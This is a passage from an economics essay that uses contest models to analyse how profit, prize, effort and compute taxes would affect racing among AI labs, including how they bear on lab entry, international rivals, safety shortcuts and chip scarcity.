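Now suppose that losers get no refund and have no other profits. Only the winner can use the deduction, and a lab's expected payoff is

$$p_i(1-t)(V-x_i) - (1-p_i)x_i = p_i(1-t)V - x_i + t\,p_i x_i$$

The last term is the expected value of the deduction. More effort increases it in two ways, since the lab has more to deduct and is more likely to win the right to deduct it. In equilibrium each of the $n$ labs spends $X/n$, and the gain from one more unit must equal its cost:

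$$\frac{n-1}{nX}(1-t)V + t\left[\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n^2}\right] = 1$$

Solving for total effort gives

$$X = \frac{n(n-1)(1-t)V}{n^2 - t(2n-1)}$$

With three labs, a prize of 900 and a rate of 50%, total effort is about 415. The effect of the tax is smaller than that of a tax on the gross prize, but it no longer disappears (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Profit tax, losers refunded | Profit tax, only the winner deducts | Tax on the gross prize |
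|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total racing effort | 600 | 600 | 415 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 150 | 381 | 450 |
| Expected profit of each lab | 100 | 50 | 35 | 50 |

The labs do worst when only the winner can deduct. Each lab would like the deduction, but it also makes rivals try harder, and the labs lose more from the extra competition than they save in tax. The government would have to raise the tax rate from 50% to 69% to bring effort down to 300 (own arithmetic).

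The deduction reduces the tax's effect on effort most when there are few labs, because each lab then has a good chance of using it. A 50% tax cuts effort by 20% with two labs, 31% with three and 45% with ten, compared with 50% in each case without the deduction (own arithmetic).

For two labs, the formula is a special case of one in Chowdhury and Sheremeta's *A generalized Tullock contest* (2010), which allows effort to cost the winner less than the loser. They call this a "lazy winner" contest. Their example is a competition to supply weapons, in which several companies build costly prototypes and the government shares the cost of the winning prototype.

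Carrying losses forward without interest gives a result in between. If a losing lab has to wait five years for profits to deduct its costs from, and discounts the future at 15% a year, the deduction is worth about half as much to it as an immediate one. With a 50% tax, total effort in the example would be about 491 (own arithmetic).

### Who pays for the revenue?

If the prize is fixed, a tax that raises revenue must reduce either the labs' effort or their profits. Glazer and Konrad call a tax burden-free if it raises revenue without making firms poorer. They also look for taxes that leave effort unchanged.

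Both cases appear in the simplest versions of their two contests. Suppose that two identical labs compete for a prize of 100, with an effort tax of 100% or a profit tax of 50% (own arithmetic):

| | Raffle: effort | Raffle: revenue | Raffle: labs' combined profit | All-pay auction: effort | All-pay auction: revenue | All-pay auction: labs' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
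| Effort tax | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Profit tax, losers refunded | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit tax, only the winner deducts | 40 | 40 | 20 | 77 | 23 | 0 |

The effort tax is burden-free in both contests, as before. The profit tax with refunds leaves effort unchanged in both, so its revenue comes out of the labs' profits. On average, the identical labs in the auction make no profit, so the government pays the losers as much in refunds as it collects from the winner.

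If only the winner can deduct, the profit tax also becomes burden-free in the auction, because there are no profits to tax. In the raffle, the tax's revenue comes partly from effort and partly from profits. Refunds would suit a finance ministry that wanted revenue without slowing research, but not a regulator that wanted less racing.

### The keenest labs slow down least

Although the average in the auction is 77, a lab may still spend any amount up to 100, as it could without the tax. A lab that spends the full 100 is certain to win and therefore to use the deduction, so the tax no longer discourages its last unit of effort.

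Minchuk and Sela find the same pattern among contestants who don't know how much their rivals value winning. Their model is an all-pay auction in which the government announces the tax rate in advance. After the contest, the government learns how much the winner valued the prize and taxes that value minus the cost of the winner's effort. Losers get no refund. They prove that the tax lowers the effort of all contestants except those who value the prize most, who almost always win.

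With two labs whose values lie between 0 and 1, all equally likely, a lab that values winning at $v$ makes an effort of

$$x(v) = \frac{1-t}{1-tv}\cdot\frac{v^2}{2}$$

A 50% tax reduces effort by 44% for a lab that values winning at 0.2, by a third at 0.5, by only 9% at 0.9, and not at all at 1. Average total effort falls by 18%, from 0.333 to 0.273 (own arithmetic). If the labs that care most about winning are also the ones that worry a regulator most, the tax's small effect on them is a serious weakness.

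Minchuk and Sela's conclusions are more favourable to taxing the winner, but their advice is for a designer who wants as much effort and revenue as possible. That designer gains from the tax because the revenue exceeds the lost effort. In the example, a 50% tax on the winner raises the sum of effort and revenue from 0.333 to 0.5, while an effort tax at the same rate leaves it at 0.333. A regulator who mainly wants less racing would prefer the effort tax, which cuts effort to 0.222 (own arithmetic).

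Minchuk and Sela show that effort returns to its untaxed level if the government covers the same share of the losers' costs as it takes of the winner's profit. When each unit of effort costs the same, the designer in their model is indifferent to this refund, because it raises effort by as much as it lowers revenue. In the example, the refund raises effort from 0.273 to 0.333 and lowers revenue from 0.227 to 0.167 (own arithmetic), and the regulator considers both changes to be for the worse.

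If each additional unit of effort costs more than the last and the tax rate is low, the designer does better with refunds than without, even if it benefits only from the highest effort. Refunding the losers makes them try harder, so the eventual winner has to try harder too. Refusing refunds to labs that fall behind therefore also takes some pressure off the leader.

### Who can use the deductions in the United States?

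For companies with plenty of taxable profit, US tax law is close to Brown's cash-flow tax. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, they can deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread that deduction over five years. They must still spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years. The act also lets them deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips and servers immediately, but they generally have to spread the cost of data-centre buildings over 39 years.

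Companies with losses benefit much less from the deduction because the government doesn't send them a refund. They can carry their losses forward indefinitely, but without interest, and the losses can offset at most 80% of taxable income in a later year. A lab that earned $10 billion after years of heavy losses would still pay tax on $2 billion, which comes to $420 million at the federal rate of 21% (own arithmetic). If another company buys a failed lab, the law limits how much of the lab's past losses the buyer can use each year.

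This divides AI developers into two groups. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses, so they can use their deductions now whether or not they win. When one of them spends $1 billion on domestic research, its federal tax bill falls by $210 million (own arithmetic). The company tax therefore does little to discourage them from racing. It may encourage them to borrow to buy new chips, because they can usually deduct the interest, within limits, as well as the full price. Brown's tax on an investment's cash flow would not allow both deductions.

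Independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made losses for most of their existence. A loss-making lab can use its deductions only if it later earns a taxable profit, which it might do even if it finishes second in the race. The winner-only formula describes the extreme case of a lab that will either win or fail. Such a lab can still get some benefit from deductions by renting chips from a profitable cloud company, which deducts their cost immediately and may pass on part of the saving in its prices.

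At the current 21% rate, the difference in total effort is modest. In the example with three labs and a prize of 900, a profit tax leaves effort at 600 if all three can use their deductions in full, and lowers it to 537 if only the winner can. A tax on the gross prize at the same rate would lower it to 474 (own arithmetic).

The tax mainly affects which firms can compete on good terms. In *Some Implications of Corporate Taxation for Rent-Seeking Activity*, Katz and Rosenberg (2000) conclude that company taxes reduce rent-seeking but favour established firms over new or unprofitable ones. The rules can shut out new corporations entirely, leaving the contest to a few profitable incumbents. Katz and Rosenberg expect similar effects in patent races.

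Suppose an established company, which can always deduct its research costs, races a start-up that can deduct them only if it wins. With a prize of 900, a 21% tax raises the established company's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The tax lowers its expected profit by 15% and the start-up's by 31%. A 50% tax would raise the established company's chance of winning to 57% (own arithmetic). Today's rate would hardly change who wins a race between two labs already in it, but it could matter more to a start-up deciding whether to enter.

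## What if labs differ in strength, can stay out, or face an untaxed rival?

If labs can stay out of the race, a prize tax may reduce racing effort more than an effort tax at the matching rate, because the prize tax makes joining less profitable. The two taxes still match when labs differ in strength, but it then matters a lot which labs pay. A tax on the front-runner alone can make the race closer and raise total effort. A country that taxes its own labs while a foreign rival pays nothing faces the same problem with either tax.

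### Which labs join the race?

A lab must pay for researchers, data and chips before it can compete. This fixed cost gives it no advantage over other labs that have paid it, so the figures for racing effort below exclude it.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, model people who can either enter a Tullock contest or take a safe payment elsewhere. Giving up the payment has the same effect as paying a fixed cost $F$. With $n$ identical labs in the race, each has an expected profit, before the fixed cost, of

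$$\frac{V}{n} - \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2} = \frac{V}{n^2}$$

Labs keep joining as long as this covers $F$, so the number that enter is $\sqrt{V/F}$, rounded down. With a prize of 900 and a fixed cost of 36, five labs enter and just break even. A sixth would lower each lab's expected profit before the fixed cost to 25.

As in the earlier examples, a 100% tax on effort alone halves total effort but leaves the labs' profits unchanged, so all five stay. A 50% prize tax reduces the expected profit to 18 with five labs, 28 with four and 50 with three, so only three enter. The difference disappears if the effort tax also covers the fixed cost, which then rises to 72 (own arithmetic):

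| | No tax | Effort tax of 100%, fixed cost exempt | Effort tax of 100%, fixed cost included | Prize tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs in the race | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total racing effort | 720 | 360 | 300 | 300 |
| Fixed costs | 180 | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 360 | 408 | 450 |
| Labs' combined profit | 0 | 0 | 84 | 42 |

Entry depends only on the ratio of the prize to the fixed cost, which both taxes halve in the last two columns.

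The exit of two labs makes a modest difference to total effort, 300 instead of 360, because the remaining labs each do more when they have fewer rivals. It makes almost none if the fixed cost is small. With a fixed cost of 1, the tax on effort alone leaves 30 labs and the prize tax 21, but total effort is 435 in one case and 429 in the other (own arithmetic). (The number of labs may also affect the risk of a catastrophe, which is a separate question.)

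If the government announces the prize tax after five labs have paid their fixed costs, none of them has a reason to quit, and total effort is 360 under both taxes. The prize tax would drive labs out later if each new generation of models required another large investment to stay in the race.

With no tax, effort and fixed costs in the example use up the entire prize. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, prove that this is nearly true in general when fixed costs are small. Total spending can look low in a race with few competitors, but if high fixed costs keep others out, the total should include those costs.

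Morgan and colleagues also tested their entry rule in a laboratory experiment with fifty rounds. More people entered when the prize was larger, as the theory predicts, but the increase was smaller than predicted. Too many people entered for the small prize, and entrants earned about 5% less than those who stayed out. Too few entered for the large prize, and entrants earned about 10% more. If AI labs behave similarly, a prize tax would drive out fewer of them than the formula suggests.

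### Evenly matched labs race hardest

Suppose that two labs compete for 900, and that a dollar spent by the stronger lab achieves as much as four dollars spent by the weaker one. In a Tullock contest, one more dollar raises lab $i$'s chance of winning by $p_1p_2/x_i$. The lab keeps spending until that improvement is worth a dollar, so

$$x_i = p_1p_2V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the prize after any prize tax, or the prize divided by $1+\tau$ under an effort tax. The product $p_1p_2$ is largest when each lab has an even chance. Equal labs would spend 225 each. Here the stronger lab wins 80% of the time, and each spends 144 (own arithmetic). The weaker lab holds back because it will probably lose anyway, and the stronger one can then relax.

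The effect is larger in an all-pay auction. The weaker lab will never spend more than 900, and the stronger lab can match that with 225. The weaker lab therefore spends nothing three quarters of the time, and total effort averages 225, compared with 900 between equal labs (own arithmetic).

A tax can restore some of the lost competition. The next table gives the effect of a 50% prize tax or a 100% effort tax, which are again interchangeable, depending on who pays it (own arithmetic):

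| Who pays | Tullock: stronger lab's effort | Tullock: weaker lab's effort | Tullock: total | All-pay: stronger lab's effort | All-pay: weaker lab's effort | All-pay: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 144 | 144 | 288 | 113 | 113 | 225 |
| Stronger lab only | 100 | 200 | 300 | 113 | 225 | 338 |
| Weaker lab only | 89 | 44 | 133 | 56 | 28 | 84 |
| Both | 72 | 72 | 144 | 56 | 56 | 113 |

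Taxing only the stronger lab raises total effort in both contests. In the all-pay auction, the stronger lab doesn't slow down, because it still has to match what the weaker lab might spend. The weaker lab, meanwhile, competes half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Taxing only the weaker lab reduces total effort more than taxing both labs does. A government that wanted only to reduce total effort would tax the weaker lab, but this would also raise the stronger lab's chance of winning the Tullock contest from 80% to 89%.

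In the Tullock contest, taxing the stronger lab raises total effort only if the gap between the labs is large. If the stronger lab's advantage were only three to one, the same tax would lower total effort from 338 to 324 (own arithmetic).

### Levelling up and levelling down

Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, look for the self-financing mix of prize taxes and subsidies that maximizes total effort. A government that wants less racing has the opposite goal, so it would use their results to see which taxes and subsidies to avoid.

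In an all-pay auction, the scheme that maximises effort makes both contestants value winning equally, as in the earlier example where total effort rose from 48 to 80. In a Tullock contest, it narrows the gap between their values but does not close it. Values of 100 and 60 would become about 86 and 76, and total effort would rise from 37.5 to 40.3 (own arithmetic). The stronger lab still wins more often, so a tax of 14 on its prize can finance a subsidy of 16 for the weaker lab, which raises the sum of the values from 160 to about 162. Making the values equal would lose this increase.

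Without the subsidy, a 40% tax on the stronger lab's prize alone lowers its value to 60, equal to the weaker lab's. Total effort then rises from 48 to 60 in the all-pay auction but falls from 37.5 to 30 in the Tullock contest (own arithmetic). In the Tullock contest, the smaller prize lowers effort by more than the closer race raises it.

Economists often argue that unequal contestants discourage each other, so levelling the field raises effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust theoretical basis for this as a general claim. Inequality reliably reduces effort in a Tullock contest where only the contestants' relative strength matters, as in the four-to-one example before any tax. If they differ in how much they value winning, total effort is

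$$\frac{v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2}$$

Total effort rises when either lab values winning more. Spreading the two values apart reduces total effort if their average stays the same, but a less equal pair can make more effort if its average is higher. Two labs that each value winning at 80 make a total effort of 40, while labs that value it at 100 and 70 make 41 (own arithmetic). Drugov and Ryvkin also give examples of other contests in which inequality raises effort. To predict what a tax on the leading lab would do, a government would therefore need to know whether that lab leads because it gets more out of each dollar or because it has more to gain.

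It would also need to know which lab is ahead. Minchuk and Sela point out that a designer who can't observe the contestants' values has to tax them all at the same rate. Frequent changes at the top of the AI rankings suggest that a tax aimed at the leader could easily hit the wrong lab.

In Mealem and Nitzan's most extreme scheme, the designer no longer has to spend the tax on a subsidy. The designer takes the weaker contestant's whole prize, so that contestant stays out, and nearly all of the stronger one's. The stronger contestant then wins with almost no effort. The designer likes this scheme for its revenue, but it would also suit a government that wanted no racing at all and was willing to choose the winner.

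### Exempting the small labs

Governments may want to exempt small labs from a tax on racing, but doing so can bring more of them into the race. In a Tullock contest, a lab stays out if its rivals' total effort is at least as large as the value it puts on winning, because even its first dollar would then add too little to its chance of winning to be worth spending. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, report that economists have used differences in what contestants stand to gain to explain why so few groups engage in political lobbying.

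Suppose two large labs value winning at 900 and a small one values it at 400. The large labs spend 450 between them, so the small lab stays out. A 50% prize tax on all three would cut total effort to 225, and the small lab would still stay out because winning would be worth only 200 to it. If the government exempts the small lab, it enters and wins 28% of the time, and total effort is 288 (own arithmetic).

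Labs could also level the race without government help if the winner can sell the prize to the loser, a possibility that Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues discuss. Resale gives the prize to whoever values it most, but it may increase the effort to win it. Suppose two labs value the prize at 100 and 60 and would agree on a price of 80. The weaker lab gains 80 by winning, because it can sell the prize. The stronger lab also gains 80, because winning saves it the 80 it would otherwise pay for the prize. Total effort rises from 37.5 to 40 in a Tullock contest and from 48 to 80 in an all-pay auction (own arithmetic).

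### When one country taxes and another doesn't

Two equally strong labs in different countries compete for 900 in a Tullock contest, and only lab A's government taxes the race. The results are as follows (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Effort tax of 100% on lab A | Prize tax of 50% on lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's effort | 225 | 100 | 100 |
| Lab B's effort | 225 | 200 | 200 |
| Total racing effort | 450 | 300 | 300 |
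| Lab A's chance of winning | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Lab A's expected profit | 225 | 100 | 50 |
| Lab B's expected profit | 225 | 400 | 400 |

A national tax slows this race, but by less than a tax on both labs, which would reduce total effort to 225. Its main drawback is that the taxed lab loses ground to its rival. Choosing a prize tax over an effort tax doesn't avoid this, because either one makes lab A behave as if the prize were 450. Unlike an effort tax on both labs, a national effort tax also lowers the taxed lab's profit, from 225 to 100.

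Lab B slows down slightly in this example because it no longer has to try as hard to beat a weakened rival. An untaxed lab that was behind would speed up instead. In the four-to-one example, the weaker lab's effort rose from 144 to 200 when the government taxed only the leader. The tax brings such a lab closer to an even chance of winning, where each extra dollar raises its odds by more. A tax so high that the untaxed lab was almost certain to win would slow both labs down.

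The same can happen between equal labs when there are more than two. Cornes and Hartley show that a lab's share of total effort $X$ in a Tullock contest is $1-X/V_i$, as long as this is positive. Its effort is therefore

$$x_i = X\left(1-\frac{X}{V_i}\right)$$

For an untaxed lab, $V_i$ stays the same while the tax on others lowers $X$. Its effort then rises until it accounts for half of the total, and falls after that. In the familiar race between three equal labs for 900, the outcome depends on how many of them face a 100% effort tax or a 50% prize tax (own arithmetic):

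| Labs that pay | Effort of each taxed lab | Effort of each untaxed lab | Total racing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 0 | 225 | 450 |
| 2 | 72 | 216 | 360 |
| 3 | 100 | – | 300 |

If only one lab pays the tax, it gives up, because its two rivals spend 450 between them and the prize is now worth only 450 to it. If two labs pay, the third raises its effort from 200 to 216 and wins 60% of the time. Total effort falls in both cases, even though the untaxed labs speed up.

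Whether the taxing country ends up poorer depends on how decisive the contest is. In the two-lab Tullock race, lab A and its government together have 200 under either tax, down from 225 without one, while lab B gains 175. In an all-pay auction between the same labs, they spend the whole prize competing when neither is taxed. A one-sided tax cuts total effort from 900 to 338, less than the 450 under a tax on both. Lab A and its government then have 113 between them instead of nothing, and lab B has 450 (own arithmetic).

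A foreign government might also respond with a subsidy. Minchuk and Sela describe a model by Konrad in which two exporting firms compete in an all-pay contest and each country can tax or subsidise its own firm. One country chooses a subsidy and the other a tax. In the two-lab Tullock race, if lab B's government responded to the tax on lab A by paying half of lab B's costs, lab B would raise its effort from 200 to 288 and lab A would cut its effort from 100 to 72. Total effort would be 360, still below the original 450, but lab A would win only one time in five (own arithmetic).

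## What does a tax on compute leave untaxed?

A tax on compute leaves researchers, data and better algorithms untaxed, along with any speed that a lab gains by skipping safety work. It therefore slows a race less than a tax at the same rate on all racing effort, whereas a prize tax lowers the return on every input. How much less it slows the race depends on how easily labs can replace compute with other inputs. While chips are scarce, a compute tax may not slow the race at all.

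Compute is still the biggest item in a lab's budget. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, which is 58% (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute's share was also above half at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

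### When labs can replace compute

Suppose that compute accounts for 60% of the cost of racing, and that everything else, which we can call talent, accounts for 40%. Effective effort is the progress that a lab gets from the two together. A common way to model this is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which $C$ is compute, $T$ is talent and $k$ is a constant:

$$e = k\,C^{0.6}\,T^{0.4}$$

A lab that wants the most progress for its money then spends 60% of its budget on compute, whatever the price. If a 100% tax doubles the price, the lab buys half as much compute and the same amount of talent. Each unit of effective effort now costs $2^{0.6}$, or 1.52, times as much. Total effort in a Tullock contest is inversely proportional to its unit cost, so effective effort falls by only 34%, even though compute falls by half.

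To halve effective effort, the tax would have to double its cost:

$$(1+\tau)^{0.6} = 2$$

The solution is a rate of about 217%. In the race between three labs for a prize of 900, the taxes compare as follows, with inputs valued at their untaxed prices (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Compute tax of 100% | Compute tax of 217% | Effort tax of 100% | Prize tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 360 | 180 | 113 | 180 | 180 |
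| Talent | 240 | 240 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Effective effort | 600 | 396 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 180 | 247 | 300 | 450 |

The 217% compute tax slows the race as much as the full effort tax, but the labs use inputs worth 353 to make progress they could have made for 300 with a better mix, and the government collects 53 less.

Cobb-Douglas is a convenient assumption, but little evidence supports it. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly labs shift from compute to researchers when compute becomes relatively more expensive. Cobb-Douglas assumes this elasticity is 1, but it would be 0 if labs needed the two in fixed proportions.

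Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from differences in wages and compute prices at AI companies. When they counted all research compute alike, they got 2.58, so researchers would replace compute easily. They then counted experiments close in size to the leading models, which need more compute as those models grow, and got a number statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates have very different implications for a compute tax (own arithmetic):

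| | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute after a 100% compute tax | down 38% | down 50% | down 72% |
| Talent after the tax | down 38% | unchanged | up by two thirds |
| Effective effort after the tax | down 38% | down 34% | down 28% |
| Tax rate that halves effective effort | 167% | 217% | none |

The disagreement over the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute hardly matters at a tax rate of 100%, but it matters a great deal at higher rates, because with an elasticity of 2.58 even an infinite compute tax would cut effective effort by only 44%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that labs measure the elasticity by giving their teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,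 twice the compute or both.

A lab can avoid part of a tax on its own compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another model, such as a rival's. Some labs already have to get by with little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai. The paper examines whether such companies can make up the difference with talent and distillation.

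The tax may miss some compute too. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final training runs were a small share of that spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so a tax on those runs alone would miss most of it. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A tax on all compute would be too broad, because it would also fall on serving customers. That took up to 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic runs all of this on one shared pool of chips, so a tax authority would struggle to separate the compute that serves customers from the rest.

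### Contests with several activities

Labs also compete in ways that have little to do with research. *Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) analyses two contestants who can each improve their odds through several activities, such as raising efficiency and lobbying officials. In the model, a contestant's strength is its efforts in all these activities multiplied together, as in a Cobb-Douglas function.

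They prove that a contestant's spending on each activity depends on the prize, how much that activity matters and the two contestants' relative strength, but not on the general level of costs. So if both labs pay a compute tax at the same rate, each buys less compute but lobbies exactly as much as before. A smaller prize, by contrast, reduces every activity.

A compute tax on only one of two equal labs changes their relative strength, but less than a tax on all effort would. If the tax rate is 100% and compute makes up 60% of costs, the taxed lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, compared with 33% under a tax on all effort (own arithmetic).

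A government could also cap compute instead of taxing it. Arbatskaya and Mialon find that a tight cap on one activity leaves effort on the others unchanged if both contestants are equally good at the capped activity. If one contestant was the favourite because of an advantage in that activity, the cap evens out the contest and both put more effort into everything else. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 900, and one pays a quarter of what the other pays for compute, perhaps because it makes its own chips. A cap so tight that compute no longer matters would raise each lab's spending on talent from 76 to 90, but the labs' combined spending would fall from 380 to 180 (own arithmetic).

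Two equally strong labs would both profit from such a cap, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that the temptation to cheat is greater when the prize is larger, the cap is tighter and the activity costs less. Doubling the cost of compute would reduce this temptation exactly as much as halving the prize, so in this case a tax on compute alone works as well as a tax on the prize.

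### Shortcuts on safety

An input tax also leaves safety shortcuts untaxed, since they save money. Suppose a lab can raise its chance of winning by two percentage points if it skips a round of tests, and expects this to cost it 12 in lost customers and repairs. If the prize is 900, the shortcut is worth 18, which is more than 12, so the lab takes it. A compute tax changes neither amount. A 50% prize tax lowers the shortcut's value to 9, so the lab runs the tests (own arithmetic).

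*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when employees' rewards depend on how they compare with colleagues, a wide pay gap encourages them to work against each other as well as to work harder. Narrowing the gap reduces this behaviour, and Lazear concludes that some narrowing makes the firm more efficient. A prize tax also narrows the gap between winner and loser. The analogy isn't perfect, since an employer wants its staff to work hard and has to accept less effort in exchange for better behaviour. A government that wants less racing would welcome both the reduced effort and the better behaviour.

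A compute tax might even encourage shortcuts. It doesn't in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, where spending on the other activities stays the same. But if skipping tests can substitute for compute more easily than the Cobb-Douglas function allows, a lab that can no longer afford a larger training run has more reason to skip them. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle this because they concern researchers rather than testing.

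### Dearer compute can raise or lower the risk of disaster

Safety work also needs compute, so a compute tax makes it dearer as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. With $X_P$ and $X_S$ for the two amounts, a lab's performance $P$ and safety $S$ are

$$P = B\,X_P^{\beta} \qquad\qquad S = A\,X_S^{\alpha}\,P^{-\theta}$$

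The exponents $\beta$ and $\alpha$ measure how well performance and safety respond to more compute, while $A$ and $B$ are constants. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 19 means the lab avoids one 19 times out of 20. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. It can be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars.

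Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives the prize only if no disaster happens, and a disaster harms every lab. In one version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety work multiplies $S$ by $2^{\alpha}$, but the extra performance divides it by $2^{\theta\beta}$. If $\theta\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, labs with more compute build less safe systems, so a tax that reduces their compute improves safety. If $\theta\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the tax makes systems less safe.

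Take two labs that each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so that the total risk is 9.75%. A disaster costs each lab as much as the prize is worth, and safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, which puts the threshold for $\theta$ at 1. If a tax doubles the price of compute, the new equilibrium is as follows (own arithmetic):

| | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
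|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on performance | down 52% | down 50% | down 41% |
| Risk of disaster after the tax | 10.9% | 9.75% | 8.7% |

The tax slows the race in every column, but in the first it also makes the outcome slightly more dangerous, so a compute tax can reduce racing effort without making anyone safer. The changes in risk are small in this example because labs partly adjust how they divide their compute.

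It isn't clear which column describes AI. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely than a weak one. They also cite work by Bai and others in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. If safety research makes good use of extra compute, the threshold is higher and a compute tax is more likely to do harm.

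They also let the government charge labs different prices. If one lab gets its compute almost free, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it can put its resources into safety. A moderate subsidy can raise the risk. When $\theta$ is high, subsidizing neither of two unequal labs is safest, but if one must be subsidized, the more productive lab is the better choice. Exempting a favoured lab from a compute tax would at most restore the untaxed price, which is still far from free.

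Even subsidising the more cautious lab can backfire. If that lab is cautious because it fears disasters more than its rival does, the subsidy puts the rival under pressure to cut corners on safety, and the cautious lab may be unable to offset the added risk. Subsidising the less cautious lab is then often safer. The case for subsidising the cautious lab is stronger if its caution comes from believing that safety is very hard to achieve, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster.

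Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, but they don't prove them in general. Labs in the model cannot enter or leave the race, and compute is their only input, so a tax on it cannot make them hire more researchers instead. If disasters did not harm the labs, taxing the prize would have the same effect as raising the price of compute, because only the ratio of the prize to that price would matter. The two taxes have different effects when labs expect a disaster to harm them too.

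### Who pays when chips are scarce?

All the calculations so far assume that labs can buy as much compute as they like at the going price, but in 2026 they often couldn't. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute. Tom's Hardware reported that the company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for extra capacity at short notice. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages. NVIDIA (2025), the largest seller of AI chips, had already announced the previous November that cloud chips were sold out.

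If the number of chips is fixed, somebody will use each one whatever the tax. Labs will pay a certain price for the last chip, tax included, so a 100% tax halves what the seller receives. The labs pay the same and use as much compute as before, and the tax comes out of the sellers' profits.

A prize tax also lowers what labs will pay for chips, so at first it too lowers the price of chips and not their number. It still reduces effective effort if labs hire fewer researchers. In the three-lab example, the outcome depends on how strongly chip supply responds to the price (own arithmetic):

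| | Supply fixed | Supply changes in proportion to price | Unlimited supply at one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, under either tax | unchanged | down 29% | down 50% |
| Price that chip sellers receive, under either tax | down 50% | down 29% | unchanged |
| Effective effort, compute tax of 100% | unchanged | down 19% | down 34% |
| Effective effort, prize tax of 50% | down 24% | down 38% | down 50% |

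The prize tax does better in each column because it also reduces spending on talent. If top researchers are as scarce as chips, its advantage is smaller, because the tax would partly lower their pay rather than the number of people working on the race.

Chip sellers could absorb a large tax before they had a reason to sell less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) put Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so a chip that sells for 100 costs about 25 to make. If supply is fixed, buyers would still pay 100 in total with the tax included. A 100% tax would then leave Nvidia with 50, and the rate could rise to almost 300% before Nvidia received only the cost of production (own arithmetic). But the margin also has to pay for designing the next chip, and it may already have peaked. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*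 (2026) reported that Nvidia expected 71% to 72% for the following quarter.

The supply of chips will probably take years to adjust to a tax on compute. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future purchases from suppliers, and the latest increase in that commitment came mainly from multiyear contracts for memory. Because it has promised to pay for these parts, Nvidia would keep making chips even if a tax reduced the price of chips.

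Nvidia is also helping its suppliers to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reported agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, which packages chips. It also reported plans for another supplier, Kinsus, to reserve more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia as it does now. A tax would eventually reduce compute by making investments like these less profitable.

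Electricity is another limit. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). If grid connections are the scarce input, part of a compute tax would fall on the owners of sites that are already connected.

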